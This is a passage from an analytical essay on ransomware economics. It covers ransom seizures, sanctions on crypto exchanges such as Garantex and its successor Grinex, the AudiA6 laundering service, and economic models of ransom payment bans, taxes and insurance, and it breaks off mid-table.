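Seizures of ransoms are rare. DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Strategy* (2024) reports that the FBI made 15 ransomware seizures or forfeitures in the 2022 fiscal year, up from a baseline of 13. That beat the department's target of a 10% increase, but officials doubted that the count measured progress, because seizures depend so much on the details of each case. The audit does not give the dollar value of the seizures and forfeitures.

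If all 15 had been as large as the Colonial recovery, they would have totaled $34.5 million, or about 6% of the $567 million that Chainalysis counts for 2022.

| Year | Seizure | Value | Ransom payments that year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Colonial Pipeline alone | $2.3 million | $983 million | 0.2% |
| 2022 | 15 US seizures, if each matched Colonial | $34.5 million | $567 million | 6% |
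| 2025 | One alleged Zeppelin operator | $2.8 million | $820 million | 0.3% |

The rows for 2021 and 2025 cover one case each, so the true shares for those years are higher. Other countries also seize ransoms, but the total seized would have to be many times larger to reduce attackers' profits much. A cash-out loss of 6% raises the break-even payment rate only from 4.6% to 4.9%. The average attack becomes unprofitable at a loss of 84%, and the 15 seizures in 2022 would have had to average about $32 million to cause that loss on their own.

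The 2025 case shows that tracing can lead to seizures when the suspect's assets are within reach. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Seizure*, Antropenko laundered ransoms through the mixer ChipMixer and by exchanging cryptocurrency for cash, which he put in banks in structured deposits, sums small enough to avoid attention. The government still seized more than $2.8 million in cryptocurrency, along with cash and other assets. Police had shut down ChipMixer in 2023, so he must have used it at least two years before the announcement. Because blockchain records are permanent, investigators may be able to trace laundering years later, even if today's tools miss it.

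By August 2025 American agents had also seized servers, domains and digital assets from the BlackSuit group, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Disruption Actions Against BlackSuit*. *Ransomware Crypto Laundering Platform Taken Out by FBI and Europol* (Palmer, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the FBI, Europol and others seized the web domain of AudiA6, a service that laundered ransoms, and arrested suspects.

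Governments can recover far larger sums from some other crimes. In November 2026 the FBI said it had seized or restrained more than $1.2 billion of the cryptocurrency that hackers had stolen from the exchange Binance a month earlier, according to ABC News' *US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026). That is more than Chainalysis's total for all ransoms in 2025. Thieves have to take whatever coins an exchange holds, which may include stablecoins that the issuer can freeze, and then launder an enormous sum under public scrutiny. An extortionist chooses the coin, collects smaller amounts, and often has a victim who would rather keep quiet.

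### Ways round tracing

Criminals could try to avoid tracing by demanding a privacy coin such as Monero, and in 2021 they seemed to be moving that way. Clifford Chance's *FinCEN Flexes New Expertise in Clear Warning to Companies* (2021) describes a rise in demands for Monero and surcharges that some attackers added for payment in Bitcoin. But over the next three years FinCEN counted only 55 payments in Monero, worth $25.8 million, compared with about $2 billion in Bitcoin. Banks and exchanges may be worse at spotting Monero ransoms, but they would have to miss nearly all of them for Monero to rival Bitcoin.

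The surcharge may help explain why Bitcoin survived. An attacker who will accept either $100,000 in Monero or $110,000 in Bitcoin is acting as though they would lose about 9% more of a Bitcoin ransom when cashing out. An attacker who expected to lose half of it would ask for double or refuse Bitcoin.

Insisting on Monero would also lose attackers some ransoms. A victim may need to find several hundred thousand dollars' worth of cryptocurrency within days, and some will give up if the coin is hard to buy. If seizures take 6% of Bitcoin ransoms and none of those in Monero, attackers would lose money by switching to Monero if it deterred more than 6% of the victims who would otherwise pay.

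Criminals can also collect in Bitcoin and switch afterwards by chain hopping, which means sending the bitcoins to a service that pays them in a different coin on another blockchain. An investigator then has to match the two payments by their size and timing, or get the service's records. Gray and colleagues traced $14.4 million of ransom money into one such service, Ren. If the second coin is Monero, its ledger does not show where the money goes next. FinCEN's figures record the coin victims paid in, so they would not include this use of Monero.

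Many criminals don't go to this much trouble. Cable and colleagues found that only 42% of the ransom addresses in their data had sent money to a mixer, and Conti's staff had their wages paid into exchanges that check identities. This makes sense if they did not expect being identified to lead to an arrest. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, most ransomware criminals live in countries that are unwilling or unable to prosecute them. Staying in such a country costs less than using a mixer and protects them better.

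### Does tracing deter?

Chainalysis's total for ransomware payments dropped in 2022 but reached a record in 2023. The drop is consistent with the Colonial recovery having frightened many criminals away, but it also coincided with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The rise in 2023 is harder to reconcile with deterrence, because criminals had no reason to think that tracing had become less effective.

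Tracing has clearly changed how criminals behave. They use fresh addresses, rushed transfers and mixers, which all take time or incur fees and so add a little to f. Tracing may occasionally leave them with coins they are afraid to move. Oosthoek and colleagues found 20% of the NetWalker group's proceeds, and 8% of the proceeds from the 2017 strain WannaCry, still at the original addresses. They suggest that the criminals had lost their keys or could not launder the money safely. But almost every other group in the data had moved everything.

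Any real deterrent effect probably comes from the risk of arrest, which is low for most ransomware criminals. The Justice Department has adjusted to this, and its Inspector General describes a shift away from arrests and indictments towards disrupting the gangs' operations. The FBI estimates that the decryption keys it gave to the Hive group's victims in one such operation spared them $130 million in ransom demands, more than 50 times what it recovered from DarkSide.

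## Does blocking exchanges and launderers cut off the money?

Governments can rarely seize a ransom they have traced, so they also try to make it hard to spend. They require exchanges to identify customers and check incoming coins, and they sanction businesses that launder the money. Criminals probably lose between 5% and 20% of each ransom as a result, far too little to make the average attack unprofitable. After Garantex, the most heavily targeted exchange, was seized, its customers had a replacement within days.

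### What each measure can stop

For an attacker who wants to turn 10 bitcoins into roubles, the first obstacle is opening an account at an exchange. *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem* (Zola, Medina and Orduna, 2024) describes how EU law came to treat exchanges as financial institutions, which must verify their customers' identities. Verification attaches a name to the account but does not by itself block any money, and the name may belong to someone the attacker paid.

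The second obstacle is screening. The exchange's software compares the address that sent the bitcoins, and often earlier addresses they passed through, with sanctions lists and tracing companies' labels. If it finds a match, the exchange can lock the coins and refuse to credit the customer, because it holds the private key. It can't reject the transfer itself, because Bitcoin transfers don't need the recipient's consent. Screening therefore catches criminals only if their coins can be linked to a listed or labelled address and the exchange checks.

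A sanctions designation, a government listing that forbids people under its jurisdiction to deal with a named person, firm or address, gives exchanges a strong reason to check whom they deal with. The most important list for cryptocurrency belongs to OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, and has included crypto addresses since 2018. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia-Based Hydra, World's Largest Darknet Market* explains that Americans must freeze and report any property of a listed party that they hold, and may not send it money or accept money from it. These rules also limit victims who want to pay. Foreign financial firms that keep dealing with a listed party may face sanctions themselves. But the owner of a listed Bitcoin address can keep spending from it as long as someone accepts the coins.

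Stablecoin issuers can freeze funds more directly. Tether, for example, can blacklist an address in the program that records everyone's balances, which stops the tokens there from moving. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) found 2,418 blacklisted addresses for Tether's dollar token and 341 for USDC, its main rival. After filtering the data, it could match only 26 of the Tether addresses and 15 of the USDC addresses to OFAC's public list. Over 94% of the freezes in the filtered data came from the issuers' own enforcement or compliance decisions, without a public OFAC listing.

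| Measure | Who carries it out | Can it stop a transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Exchange | No, but it ties the account to a name |
| Deposit screening | Exchange | Not the deposit, but the exchange can lock the coins afterwards |
| Sanctions designation | Government | No, but it deters others from accepting the coins |
| Stablecoin freeze | Issuer | Yes, for that issuer's tokens |

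A freeze by a coin's issuer is the only measure that can stop a transfer on the ledger, but it barely applies to ransoms because victims pay in Bitcoin, which has no issuer. If criminals later convert the ransom into a stablecoin, its issuer can still freeze the funds, provided the criminals hold them long enough.

### What happened to listed addresses

Zola and colleagues examined what sanctioned parties did after OFAC listed them. They studied the 43 people and companies on the list in February 2024 that had Bitcoin addresses, which had 387 addresses between them. OFAC had listed 23 of these parties for malicious cyber activity, which covers much more than ransomware, and ten for drug trading. For each party, the researchers compared all transactions before the listing with those in the following week, the following month and the whole period from the listing to 11 February 2024.

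After the listing, about half of the parties stopped moving money through their listed addresses. Twenty-one received no more money there, and 25 sent none. Seven were still moving funds within the first week.

The figure for sending is more informative, because only someone with the private key can send money, but a stranger can send a few cents to a listed address without the owner doing anything. Some of the later activity was that small. The parties listed under one of the Iran programmes had a single transaction after their listing, worth a dollar or less. So 18 of the 43 clearly carried on, but the four that only received money may not have done anything.

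The amounts fell much more sharply than the number of active parties:

| Reason for listing | Moved before listing | Moved after listing |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber activity | $8.3 billion | $3 million |
| Drug trading | $120 million | $8 million |
| North Korea (larger of two programmes) | $240 million | $209,000 |
| Harmful activities of the Russian state | $39 million | $162 |

Zola and colleagues conclude that sanctions work poorly against cyber and drug offenders, because these offenders kept making transactions after being sanctioned. But in the same figures, the money moved by the cyber group fell by more than 99.9%, which could support the opposite conclusion.

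Neither conclusion is reliable. The "before" figures cover an address's whole life, while the "after" figures cover only about four months for the six drug offenders that OFAC listed in October 2023. Many criminal addresses also become inactive without being listed. Ransomware services usually empty a receiving address within hours, so one that OFAC lists a year later would have been inactive anyway. The study has no comparison group of similar addresses that OFAC did not list.

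The biggest problem with the test is that criminals can create new addresses for free. The test would count a criminal who switched to a new address on the day of the listing as having stopped. At most 25 of the 43 parties gave up using Bitcoin, and the real number could be much lower. The researchers suggest that future work use address clustering to look for the missing addresses.

Zola and colleagues also identified 340 of the addresses that received coins directly from a listed party. Of these, 331 belonged to exchanges and only one belonged to a mixer. They infer that sanctioned parties prefer to cash out at exchanges rather than use dedicated laundering services.

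The data don't fully support this inference. The 340 identified addresses were about 8% of those that received coins, and the researchers counted addresses, not the amount of money each received. Exchanges have very many addresses, and mixer operators who want to stay in business try to keep theirs off public lists. But other evidence supports the inference. Zola and colleagues cite an analysis of 182 addresses belonging to members of the ransomware group Conti, in which exchanges were involved in 71% of transactions and mixers in 8%.

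### Garantex and its successors

Only $162 moved after the Russian listings, the best result on this test. That figure may be weak evidence of success, judging by the history of Garantex, a Moscow exchange that OFAC listed under the same executive order.

In late 2021, the US Treasury sanctioned two exchanges, SUEX and Chatex, that operated from Federation Tower, the Moscow skyscraper where a larger exchange, Garantex, did much of its business. Garantex lost its Estonian licence in February 2022, and the Treasury sanctioned it on 5 April 2022. The Treasury linked more than $100 million of Garantex's transactions to criminals and darknet markets, including nearly $6 million from the ransomware group Conti.

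Garantex kept trading for almost three years after its designation. Prosecutors allege that it moved its operating wallets to new addresses every day so that American exchanges could not recognise and block its transfers, according to the US Justice Department's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation*. Between April 2019 and March 2025 it processed at least $96 billion. TRM Labs' *Garantex, Grinex, and the A7A5 Token* estimates that, after the designation, Garantex handled more than 70% of all cryptocurrency moving to and from sanctioned parties and places. With that much other business, Garantex did not need ransomware gangs as customers and could survive being shut out of much of the regulated market.

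Ransomware gangs did not depend on Garantex either. The Treasury traced $6 million from Conti to Garantex, about a third of what Gray and colleagues traced from the group to Huobi and half of what they traced to Binance. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but even closing Garantex completely in 2022 would have left Conti with its larger outlets.

The authorities closed Garantex on 6 March 2025. American agents seized three web domains, German and Finnish police seized servers, and the US authorities froze more than $26 million. This was much more forceful than a sanctions designation, but the owners seem to have expected it. TRM Labs found that a successor called Grinex had been incorporated in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024. In January 2025, Garantex began moving funds from its wallets into A7A5, a new stablecoin tied to the rouble.

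Within days of the seizure, Telegram channels linked to Garantex were advertising Grinex, a new exchange with the same interface. Grinex credited Garantex's customers with A7A5 tokens equal to their frozen balances, so a customer who had been laundering a ransom could recover the money, at least on paper. A7A5's Kyrgyz issuer had ties to a sanctioned Russian bank, so Western police could not expect it to help with freezes as Tether does.

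On 14 August 2025, the United States sanctioned Grinex and the company behind the A7A5 token, and renewed its sanctions on Garantex. Grinex had already moved billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, according to a Financial Times investigation that ICIJ (2025) cites. The EU banned all transactions in A7A5 that October, but the token's reported turnover had reached $100 billion by early 2026, according to The Moscow Times (2026).

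Sanctions had not stopped Grinex, but it suspended operations after somebody took $13.74 million from it on 15 April 2026. Grinex blamed Western intelligence agencies. According to The Hacker News (2026), Chainalysis raised the possibility that insiders had staged the attack. Whoever took the money quickly swapped the stolen Tether, which its issuer can freeze, for tokens that no issuer can freeze. TokenSpot, an exchange that TRM Labs considers a likely front for Grinex, lost less than $5,000 in the same attack and was fully open again the next day.

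Pressure on the remaining exchanges has since grown. In May 2026 Britain sanctioned several more, including HTX (formerly Huobi), according to PISM's *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*. The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchanges Bitget, MEXC End Services for Customers in Russia and Belarus* (2026) reports that the two exchanges stopped serving customers in those countries in October. KuCoin followed later that month. Losing several large exchanges at once may hurt Russian launderers more than losing Garantex did, because the whole market is harder to rebuild than one firm, but it is too early to tell.

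### What laundering costs

Launderers' fees are the most direct evidence on f, the cash-out loss. Police shut down one launderer, AudiA6, on 10 June 2026. According to Europol's statement in FDIC OIG's *Ransomware gangs cut off from EUR 336 million ‘AudiA6’ crypto laundering pipeline*, customers sent coins to AudiA6's wallets and got different coins back within about an hour, minus a commission of 3% to 10%.

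The service used thousands of accounts at ordinary exchanges. The exchanges had checked identities as the law required, but the accounts were opened with stolen or purchased ones. Investigators found more than 6,000 sets of identity records for these accounts. AudiA6 allegedly laundered €336 million between 2022 and 2025, which averages about €56,000 for each of 6,000 identities, a sum that might not attract much attention.

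The existence of AudiA6 is evidence that exchange controls have some effect, because a criminal who could safely open an account in their own name would have no reason to pay a stranger up to 10%. But the price does not seem to have risen much. The Hacker News (2026) cites an estimate by the security firm Intel 471 that AudiA6 charged between 3% and 5.5% in November 2021. US prosecutors quote an advertisement offering the service for up to 5%, according to the IRS's *Two charged in connection with cryptocurrency money laundering service* (2026). Europol's upper figure of 10% may reflect dirtier coins or a later price rise. Either way, years of sanctions on exchanges did not make laundering prohibitively expensive.

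The commission is only part of f. AudiA6 returned cryptocurrency, so its customers still had to pay someone to turn it into cash. Police also seize a few ransoms, though probably no more than 6% by value, even on generous assumptions. With these included, f ranges from 5% to 20%. Using Galinkin's cost figures, that raises the break-even payment rate to 5.7% at most. Even if only 20% of victims pay, f would have to reach about 77% before the average attack lost money.

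The range could be too low for some groups. The largest gangs have to launder tens of millions of dollars, and a service built on small accounts may not be able to handle that quickly. Fees also don't account for the risk that a launderer keeps the money or is working with the police. But some criminals pay less than 5%. Conti's members, for example, sent much of their money straight to large exchanges.

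Closing AudiA6 probably had little effect on total ransom payments. About 10,333 bitcoins, worth $389 million at the time, passed through it from 2021. Even if all of that money had come from ransoms, it would equal only about a ninth of the ransom payments Chainalysis counts for 2022 to 2025. Investigators could trace only $19.2 million directly to darknet markets, ransomware groups and other known criminal sources, though more arrived indirectly. They froze or seized about €778,000 in cryptocurrency, less than a quarter of one percent of what the service allegedly laundered.

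The arrests may matter more than the money, because people who know how to run thousands of false accounts are harder to replace than a website. Police caught two alleged administrators in Georgia after searching the devices of a suspect whom Polish police had arrested nine months earlier. Exchanges can also now use the published email domains to find accounts that AudiA6 registered.

It is unclear whether earlier crackdowns drove customers to AudiA6. The platform had been running since 2021, before OFAC sanctioned Garantex, although the incident-response firm Arete says it emerged after authorities disrupted Garantex and another exchange, Cryptex. AudiA6 may well have picked up some of Garantex's customers. The move from Garantex to Grinex is much better evidence of displacement, because the same network transferred customers and their balances from one exchange to the other.

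None of this shows that blocking exchanges has reduced attacks. Zola and colleagues measured transactions at listed addresses, not attacks. The timing does not suggest a large effect either. Payments reached a record the year after the first Garantex sanctions, and the number of victims that groups claimed kept rising after police seized Garantex and closed AudiA6. Attacks might have risen faster without these measures.

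### Why it worked for credit cards

Payment controls have done much better against another kind of online crime. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied websites that sold counterfeit software and unlicensed medicines, mostly through spam. The sellers took credit cards, so each needed an account at an acquiring bank, which collects card payments for a merchant. In earlier work, members of the team had found that three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods they examined.

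The researchers tried to place 676 orders with 40 sales networks over about two years, and 429 went through. They used records from the banks that had issued their cards to identify which acquiring bank had collected each payment. Meanwhile, some companies whose brands the sellers were copying had also begun to make test purchases. These companies reported the results to the card network, which identified the acquiring bank and threatened it with fines. The bank usually closed the seller's account within 30 days.

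Banks that accept risky merchants typically hold back 10% of each merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds. A seller whose account was closed could forfeit all of that money, sometimes more than $1 million, and could take weeks to find a new bank.

To see what sellers did next, McCoy and colleagues looked at the next order they placed after an account went out of use:

| What happened to the next order | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
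|---|---|---|
| Went through at the same bank | 11% | 36% |
| Went through at a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| No further order succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Complaints mainly drove sellers to other banks. Sellers who drew complaints were hardly more likely to stop selling altogether, and among medicine sellers, the share with no further successful orders was lower after a complaint (13%) than without one (18%). Some orders may also have failed only because the seller had spotted the researchers.

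The software sellers did much worse. After complaints, six of their 16 accounts (38%) led to no further successful order, but that is a small sample. The sellers' statements to each other are better evidence. In November 2011, one network announced that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum member soon wrote that all the software networks had closed. One major manufacturer had targeted every network and every new account, so a bank that took on such a seller could expect trouble within weeks. The complaints about medicines were less thorough, and those networks mostly survived.

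Sellers found ways around the controls. Some stopped offering the brand that had complained. Others disguised their transactions as groceries or cosmetics, and one processed its payments through a Spanish car rental agency. Several began to demand identity documents to keep out test buyers, but one affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. A few tried PayPal or Bitcoin, but neither worked.

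That last failure shows the most important difference from ransomware. Someone buying cheap software will give up if the seller won't take a card, but a hospital with encrypted files can't buy the decryption key from anyone else, so it will learn to buy Bitcoin if the attacker insists.

The card networks also had power that no government has over cryptocurrency. Visa could fine a bank in Latvia or Mauritius or cut it off from card payments, and almost any bank would give up a few dubious merchants to avoid that. Garantex, however, could lose its licence and keep trading, because Bitcoin transfers do not require membership of a network like Visa's. Its owners also had a replacement exchange ready before the police acted, while the software sellers had to persuade a new bank to accept them.

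Payment interventions can work against services that attack computers as well as those that sell fakes. Park (2016) found in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* that undermining the payment system of services that knock websites offline for a fee could limit their operators and make accepting payments riskier. But those services also depend on willing customers, who can spend their money elsewhere.

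In ransomware, the closest equivalent to the three banks is on the victims' side, where the exchange Gemini and one unlabelled group of addresses supplied nearly all the traced payments to Conti and Ryuk. A government that wants to interrupt ransoms at a handful of firms would have to act where victims buy their bitcoin.

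## When should a payment ban work in theory?

The simplest way to stop victims from paying ransoms is to ban payment. A ban hurts current victims to protect future ones, so it is worth having only if a payment does more harm to others than it spares the payer. In the models, that depends mainly on how much victims lose by refusing and whether attackers adjust their demands. A ban that covers only a few of the attackers' targets has little effect either way.

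### The harm to other firms

A ransom helps fund the next attack and encourages criminals to make it, but the victim who pays bears only a small part of the resulting harm. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. In the University of Kansas' *Corporate victims of ransomware may make matters worse by paying attackers* (2025), information-systems researcher Debabrata Dey gives the example of a paper factory that pollutes a river and harms the fishermen downstream.

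Suppose the same attackers threaten 100 firms. They lock one firm's files and demand $400,000. Refusing would cost that firm $1 million in lost business and repairs. If it pays, each of the 100 firms, including the payer, can expect to lose another $8,000 to later attacks.

Paying saves the victim $600,000, and only $8,000 of the later losses fall on the victim, so the victim pays. Across all 100 firms, those losses total 100 × $8,000 = $800,000, which is $200,000 more than the victim saved. Any other firm would also pay in the victim's place, so a ban on paying would leave the firms better off on average.

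Now suppose refusing costs $2 million. Paying then saves the victim $1.6 million and still costs the firms as a group $800,000, so each payment the ban stops leaves them $800,000 worse off overall.

| Cost of refusing | What the victim does without a ban | Effect of a ban on the 100 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Below $408,000 | Refuses | None |
| $408,000 to $1.2 million | Pays | They gain |
| Above $1.2 million | Pays | They lose |

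The upper limit depends on the $8,000 figure, which is invented. At $4,000 the limit would be $800,000, and a ban would do harm even in the first case. Nobody has a good estimate of the real number for ransomware. According to research that Laszka and colleagues cite, concessions to terrorist kidnappers encourage substantially more kidnappings, which is some evidence that the effect exists.

*The Uneasy Case for a Ransom Tax* (Nieuwesteeg and Faure, 2023) points out that the harm also varies with the type of attack. When criminals attack a single company, as they did Colonial Pipeline, that company's refusal to pay would deny them their whole return. But in 2021 the group REvil reached many firms at once through Kaseya, a software supplier. One firm's refusal hardly reduces the return from such an attack, and even a whole country's refusal may have little effect.

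Governments face the same problem as firms. If only 30 of the 100 firms are in one country, a payment there saves the victim $600,000 and costs that country's firms $240,000 in later losses. A government that counted only its own firms would allow the payment, although the 100 firms together would gain from a ban.

Refusing to pay can also harm outsiders. A city may lose its electricity if a power company refuses, and patients suffer if a hospital does. Suppose the victim in the first case is a hospital, and refusing would cost its patients $500,000 on top of the hospital's own $1 million. A ban would then do harm, because paying saves $1.1 million in all, more than the $800,000 it costs the other potential victims and the hospital later.

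### Backups change the answer

The cost of refusing isn't fixed, because good backups lower it. Laszka and colleagues express this as a limit on the ransom that a victim will pay:

ransom ≤ L / b

where L is the loss from missing data at a standard level of backup and b is the firm's backup effort relative to that standard. A firm that would lose $1 million at the standard level would lose $500,000 if it backed up twice as often, so it would pay no more than that.

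A firm's backups also protect other firms, since attackers give up if ransoms no longer cover their costs. But a firm that improves its backups gets only a small part of this benefit, so firms tend to invest too little in them. Laszka and colleagues simulated 100 identical firms with hypothetical costs. When a unit of backup effort cost less than 0.5, firms acting in their own interest backed up enough to deter the attacker. Between 0.5 and 1, they backed up too little to deter the attacks, although all of them would have done better by coordinating to prevent them. Above 1, deterrence cost the firms more than it was worth.

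Firms skimp even more on backups when they have the option of paying a ransom. In the model, a firm that expects a ransom low enough to pay backs up only against ordinary failures, such as a broken disk. A ban would remove the option to pay. If ransomware and ordinary failures would cause equal losses and the chance of a successful attack is 50%, the formula implies that a firm that can't pay would put about 22% more effort into backups.

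Better backups also make a ban less costly. In the example, cutting the cost of refusing to pay from $2 million to $1 million turns the ban from harmful to helpful, and cutting it below $408,000 makes the ban unnecessary. This supports helping victims recover before forbidding them to pay. The Ransomware Task Force, a group of experts from industry and government, took roughly this view when it declined to call for an immediate ban, according to IBM's *Should there be a total ban on ransomware payments?*. Backups do not, however, stop criminals from publishing stolen data.

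### Attackers who adjust their demands

Two papers by the same researchers reach different conclusions about bans, largely because only the second models how attackers respond. In *Should We Outlaw Ransomware Payments?* (2021), Dey and Lahiri model two firms over many periods. Each payment raises both firms' chance of a break-in in the next period, but the ransom stays fixed.

If the basic chance of a break-in is 10%, each payment raises it by ten percentage points, and firms value next period's money at 90% of today's, then under the model's formulas a ban reduces firms' total costs only if refusing costs between 10% and 22% more than the ransom. This range is narrow, and a government can't tell which firms are in it because only the firms know what refusing would cost them. Dey and Lahiri concluded that a ban would probably be overkill. They preferred to tax ransoms and give aid to victims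 who refuse to pay.

With more firms, there is a wider range of costs at which a victim pays even though paying is bad for the group. *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks* (Dey and Lahiri, 2025) extends the model to any number of firms, and the arithmetic of the 100-firm example matches a two-period version in the paper's supplement. With 100 firms, a victim in that version pays if the extra cost of refusing is more than 2% of the ransom, but paying is good for the group only if the extra cost is more than 200%. The main model has no final period, so today's payment also leads to later payments, which encourage still more attacks. As a result, an upper limit of 50% in the two-period version becomes 100% in the main model.

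If attackers keep their demands fixed, a tax can work better than a ban. In the example, a tax of $792,000 on each ransom would equal the harm to the other 99 firms. Victims who would lose less than $1.2 million by refusing would then refuse, and those who would lose more would pay. The government wouldn't need to know how much each victim would lose. A subsidy for refusing can also change a victim's decision, though taxpayers have to fund it.

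Attackers who know how much a victim would lose by refusing have no reason to ask for only $400,000. They might demand $950,000 from the firm that would lose $1 million and $1.9 million from the firm that would lose $2 million. Paying then saves the victims only $50,000 and $100,000, but harms the group at least as much as before, so a ban now helps in both cases. Dey and Lahiri prove that, in their model, a ban always lowers the firms' total costs if attackers set their demands strategically and every firm obeys the ban.

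A tax is less effective against such attackers because they can lower their demands to make room for it. With a 150% tax, they could still ask the first firm for almost $397,000, since the ransom, the tax and the firm's share of later losses would come to slightly less than $1 million. Without the tax, they could have demanded up to $992,000, so the tax would reduce the ransom by 60% but not stop the payment. Dey and Lahiri find that attackers always choose a demand that some firms will pay, and that a tax or subsidy may even make victims more likely to pay, so they conclude that prohibition may be the only remedy.

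In practice, DeadBolt asked every victim for about the same sum, while more sophisticated groups look for a victim's financial statements and insurance policy before they name a price, according to research cited in *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand* (Perdikakis, 2026). The case for a ban is therefore stronger against the groups that study their victims.

Insurance alters the price those groups can charge. In Perdikakis's model, the most a victim will pay is

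cost of refusing − insurance for that cost + insurance for the ransom

If a firm would lose $1 million by refusing to pay a ransom, and its insurance would cover $700,000 of that loss, it would pay up to $300,000. If the policy also contributed $200,000 towards a ransom, the firm would pay up to $500,000. When attackers can see the policy, good cover for recovery lowers their demands. When they can't, and firms are short of cash, insurance can raise ransom payments and leave firms worse off than if they had none. Perdikakis finds that a legal cap on cover for ransoms can restore the benefit of insurance, which makes it a milder alternative to a ban.

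### A laboratory test

*Coping with Digital Extortion* (Chen, Wang and Lang, 2022) tested how people respond when someone urges them not to pay. Players recruited online spent 30 rounds in groups of three, each with one attacker and two defenders. A working version of the paper gives the full design and results.

Each defender had data worth 100 points and could spend 30 points on security, which cut an attack's chance of success from 80% to 30%. The attacker saw who had invested, then either took a safe 40 points or attacked one defender and named a ransom. If the attack succeeded and the defender refused to pay, both got nothing. Fully rational defenders would always have invested, which would have left the attacker no reason to attack.

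| | No message | "You should not pay" | "62% refused" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks that led to payment | 49.6% | 31.9% | 47.5% |
| Average ransom demanded (points) | 66 | 53 | 58 |
| Rounds with an attack | 50.2% | 39.4% | 41.7% |

The message that defenders should refuse to pay in order to discourage future attacks reduced both payments and ransom demands. The message that 62% of defenders in an earlier session had refused to pay reduced only the demands. Neither message had a statistically significant effect on the number of attacks.

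The attack rate may still have changed, because there were only 20 groups without a message and 22 with the instruction not to pay, and attack rates varied widely between groups. A rough calculation from the reported spread puts the instruction's effect between a fall of 37 percentage points and a rise of 15.

The attackers' behaviour is a bigger problem. With no message, a successful attack earned them about 33 points on average (49.6% of 66), so an attempt was worth only about 26 points even against a defender who hadn't invested. They attacked in half the rounds, although not attacking guaranteed them 40 points. The instruction not to pay lowered the value of an attempt to about 14 points, and they still attacked in 39% of rounds. Perhaps they enjoyed attacking more than taking the safe points. Professional criminals with other ways to earn a living would probably respond more strongly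 to a fall in profit.

Chen and colleagues also tested a 15-point fine for paying. Attackers lowered their demands, but neither the payment rate nor the attack rate changed significantly. This fits Dey and Lahiri's warning that attackers can absorb a penalty by asking for less. The experiment did not include an outright ban.

### The case for a ransom tax

A tax can still hurt attackers who respond by asking for less. *Ransomware Payments Should Require a Sin Tax*, a forum post, proposes a rate that rises gradually on a published schedule. At a 100% rate, a victim willing to spend at most $1 million in total could give the attacker only $500,000. Halving every ransom would double the break-even payment rate, just as seizing half of every ransom would, but without the need to trace payments.

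Nieuwesteeg and Faure consider combining a tax on ransom payments with a subsidy for victims who refuse to pay. In their example, a firm faces a ransom of €100,000 and would lose €800,000 by refusing. With a €1 million tax and a €600,000 subsidy, paying costs €1.1 million and refusing costs €200,000, so the firm refuses. Refusing still costs more than the original ransom, which leaves the firm a reason to improve its security.

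Attackers can get around a tax set as a percentage of the ransom, here 1,000%, by cutting their demand. Nieuwesteeg and Faure note that a €10,000 ransom would cost the victim €110,000 with the tax, which is less than the cost of refusing. The attackers could get up to about €18,000. That is 82% less than they first asked for, close to the 84% reduction that would make the average attack unprofitable if 28% of victims pay. Much of this reduction depends on the subsidy, without which the victim would pay a ransom of up to about €73,000.

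Collecting the tax would be hard because victims would have to report their own payments, and a higher rate would give them more reason to hide them. Attackers could also disguise a ransom as monthly fees for "security monitoring". In many countries, companies can often deduct ransoms as a business expense, and ending that deduction would be a modest first step.

The one advantage of a tax over a ban is that a victim facing ruin can still pay, but this advantage disappears at very high tax rates. Nieuwesteeg and Faure warn that firms with no backups could then go bankrupt, as they could under a ban.

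### Bans that cover only some victims

A targeted payment ban applies only to certain kinds of victim, such as public bodies. Suppose attackers hit 1,000 organisations, 250 of which would normally pay. A ban covers 200 of the 1,000, including 50 that would have paid. If all 50 obey, the number of payers drops to 200 and the payment rate drops from 25% to 20%.

More generally, if a ban covers a share s of targets, a share q of them complies, and attackers can't tell who is covered, then

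new payment rate = p × (1 − sq)

Starting from 25%, this gives:

| Share of targets covered (s) | If half comply (q = 0.5) | If all comply (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.5% | 20% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 13.8% | 2.5% |

The payment rate would fall below Galinkin's break-even rate of 4.6% only if sq exceeded about 82%. A ban covering every victim would not achieve this if a fifth of them ignored it, because sq would then be 80%.

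A smaller fall can still prevent some attacks, because some targets are less profitable than average. If an attempt costs $7,800 and the likely ransom is $35,000, the attacker breaks even when 22% of victims pay. The attempt is worth making if 25% pay but not if 20% do. A partial ban would therefore protect the least profitable targets first.

The formula assumes that covered victims would otherwise have paid as often as everyone else. If only 10% of them would have paid, a fully obeyed ban on a fifth of targets lowers the overall rate only from 25% to 23%. The total paid in ransoms could also fall proportionally less than the payment rate, because the victims most likely to break the law are those with the most to lose, and they may pay the largest ransoms.

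Attackers can often tell who is covered, because a city council or a public hospital is easy to recognise. A well-enforced ban then protects those bodies and makes everyone else a relatively better target. Laszka and colleagues find this displacement in a version of their model with two groups of organisations. When one group becomes more lucrative, the attacker concentrates on it, and the other group is better off. RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports that some people responding to a UK proposal had a similar fear that a threshold-based rule would lead attackers to lower their demands or turn to smaller firms.

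Exemptions create the same problem. Dey and Lahiri suggest that a ban could exempt firms for which refusing to pay would be ruinous. This makes sense if ransom demands are fixed, but attackers who can identify the exempt firms would know which victims are both desperate and legally allowed to pay.

### The conditions a ban needs

Several conditions must hold for a payment ban to reduce attacks and leave potential victims better off overall, and outsiders can check only some of them.

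| Condition | Can anyone observe it? |
|---|---|
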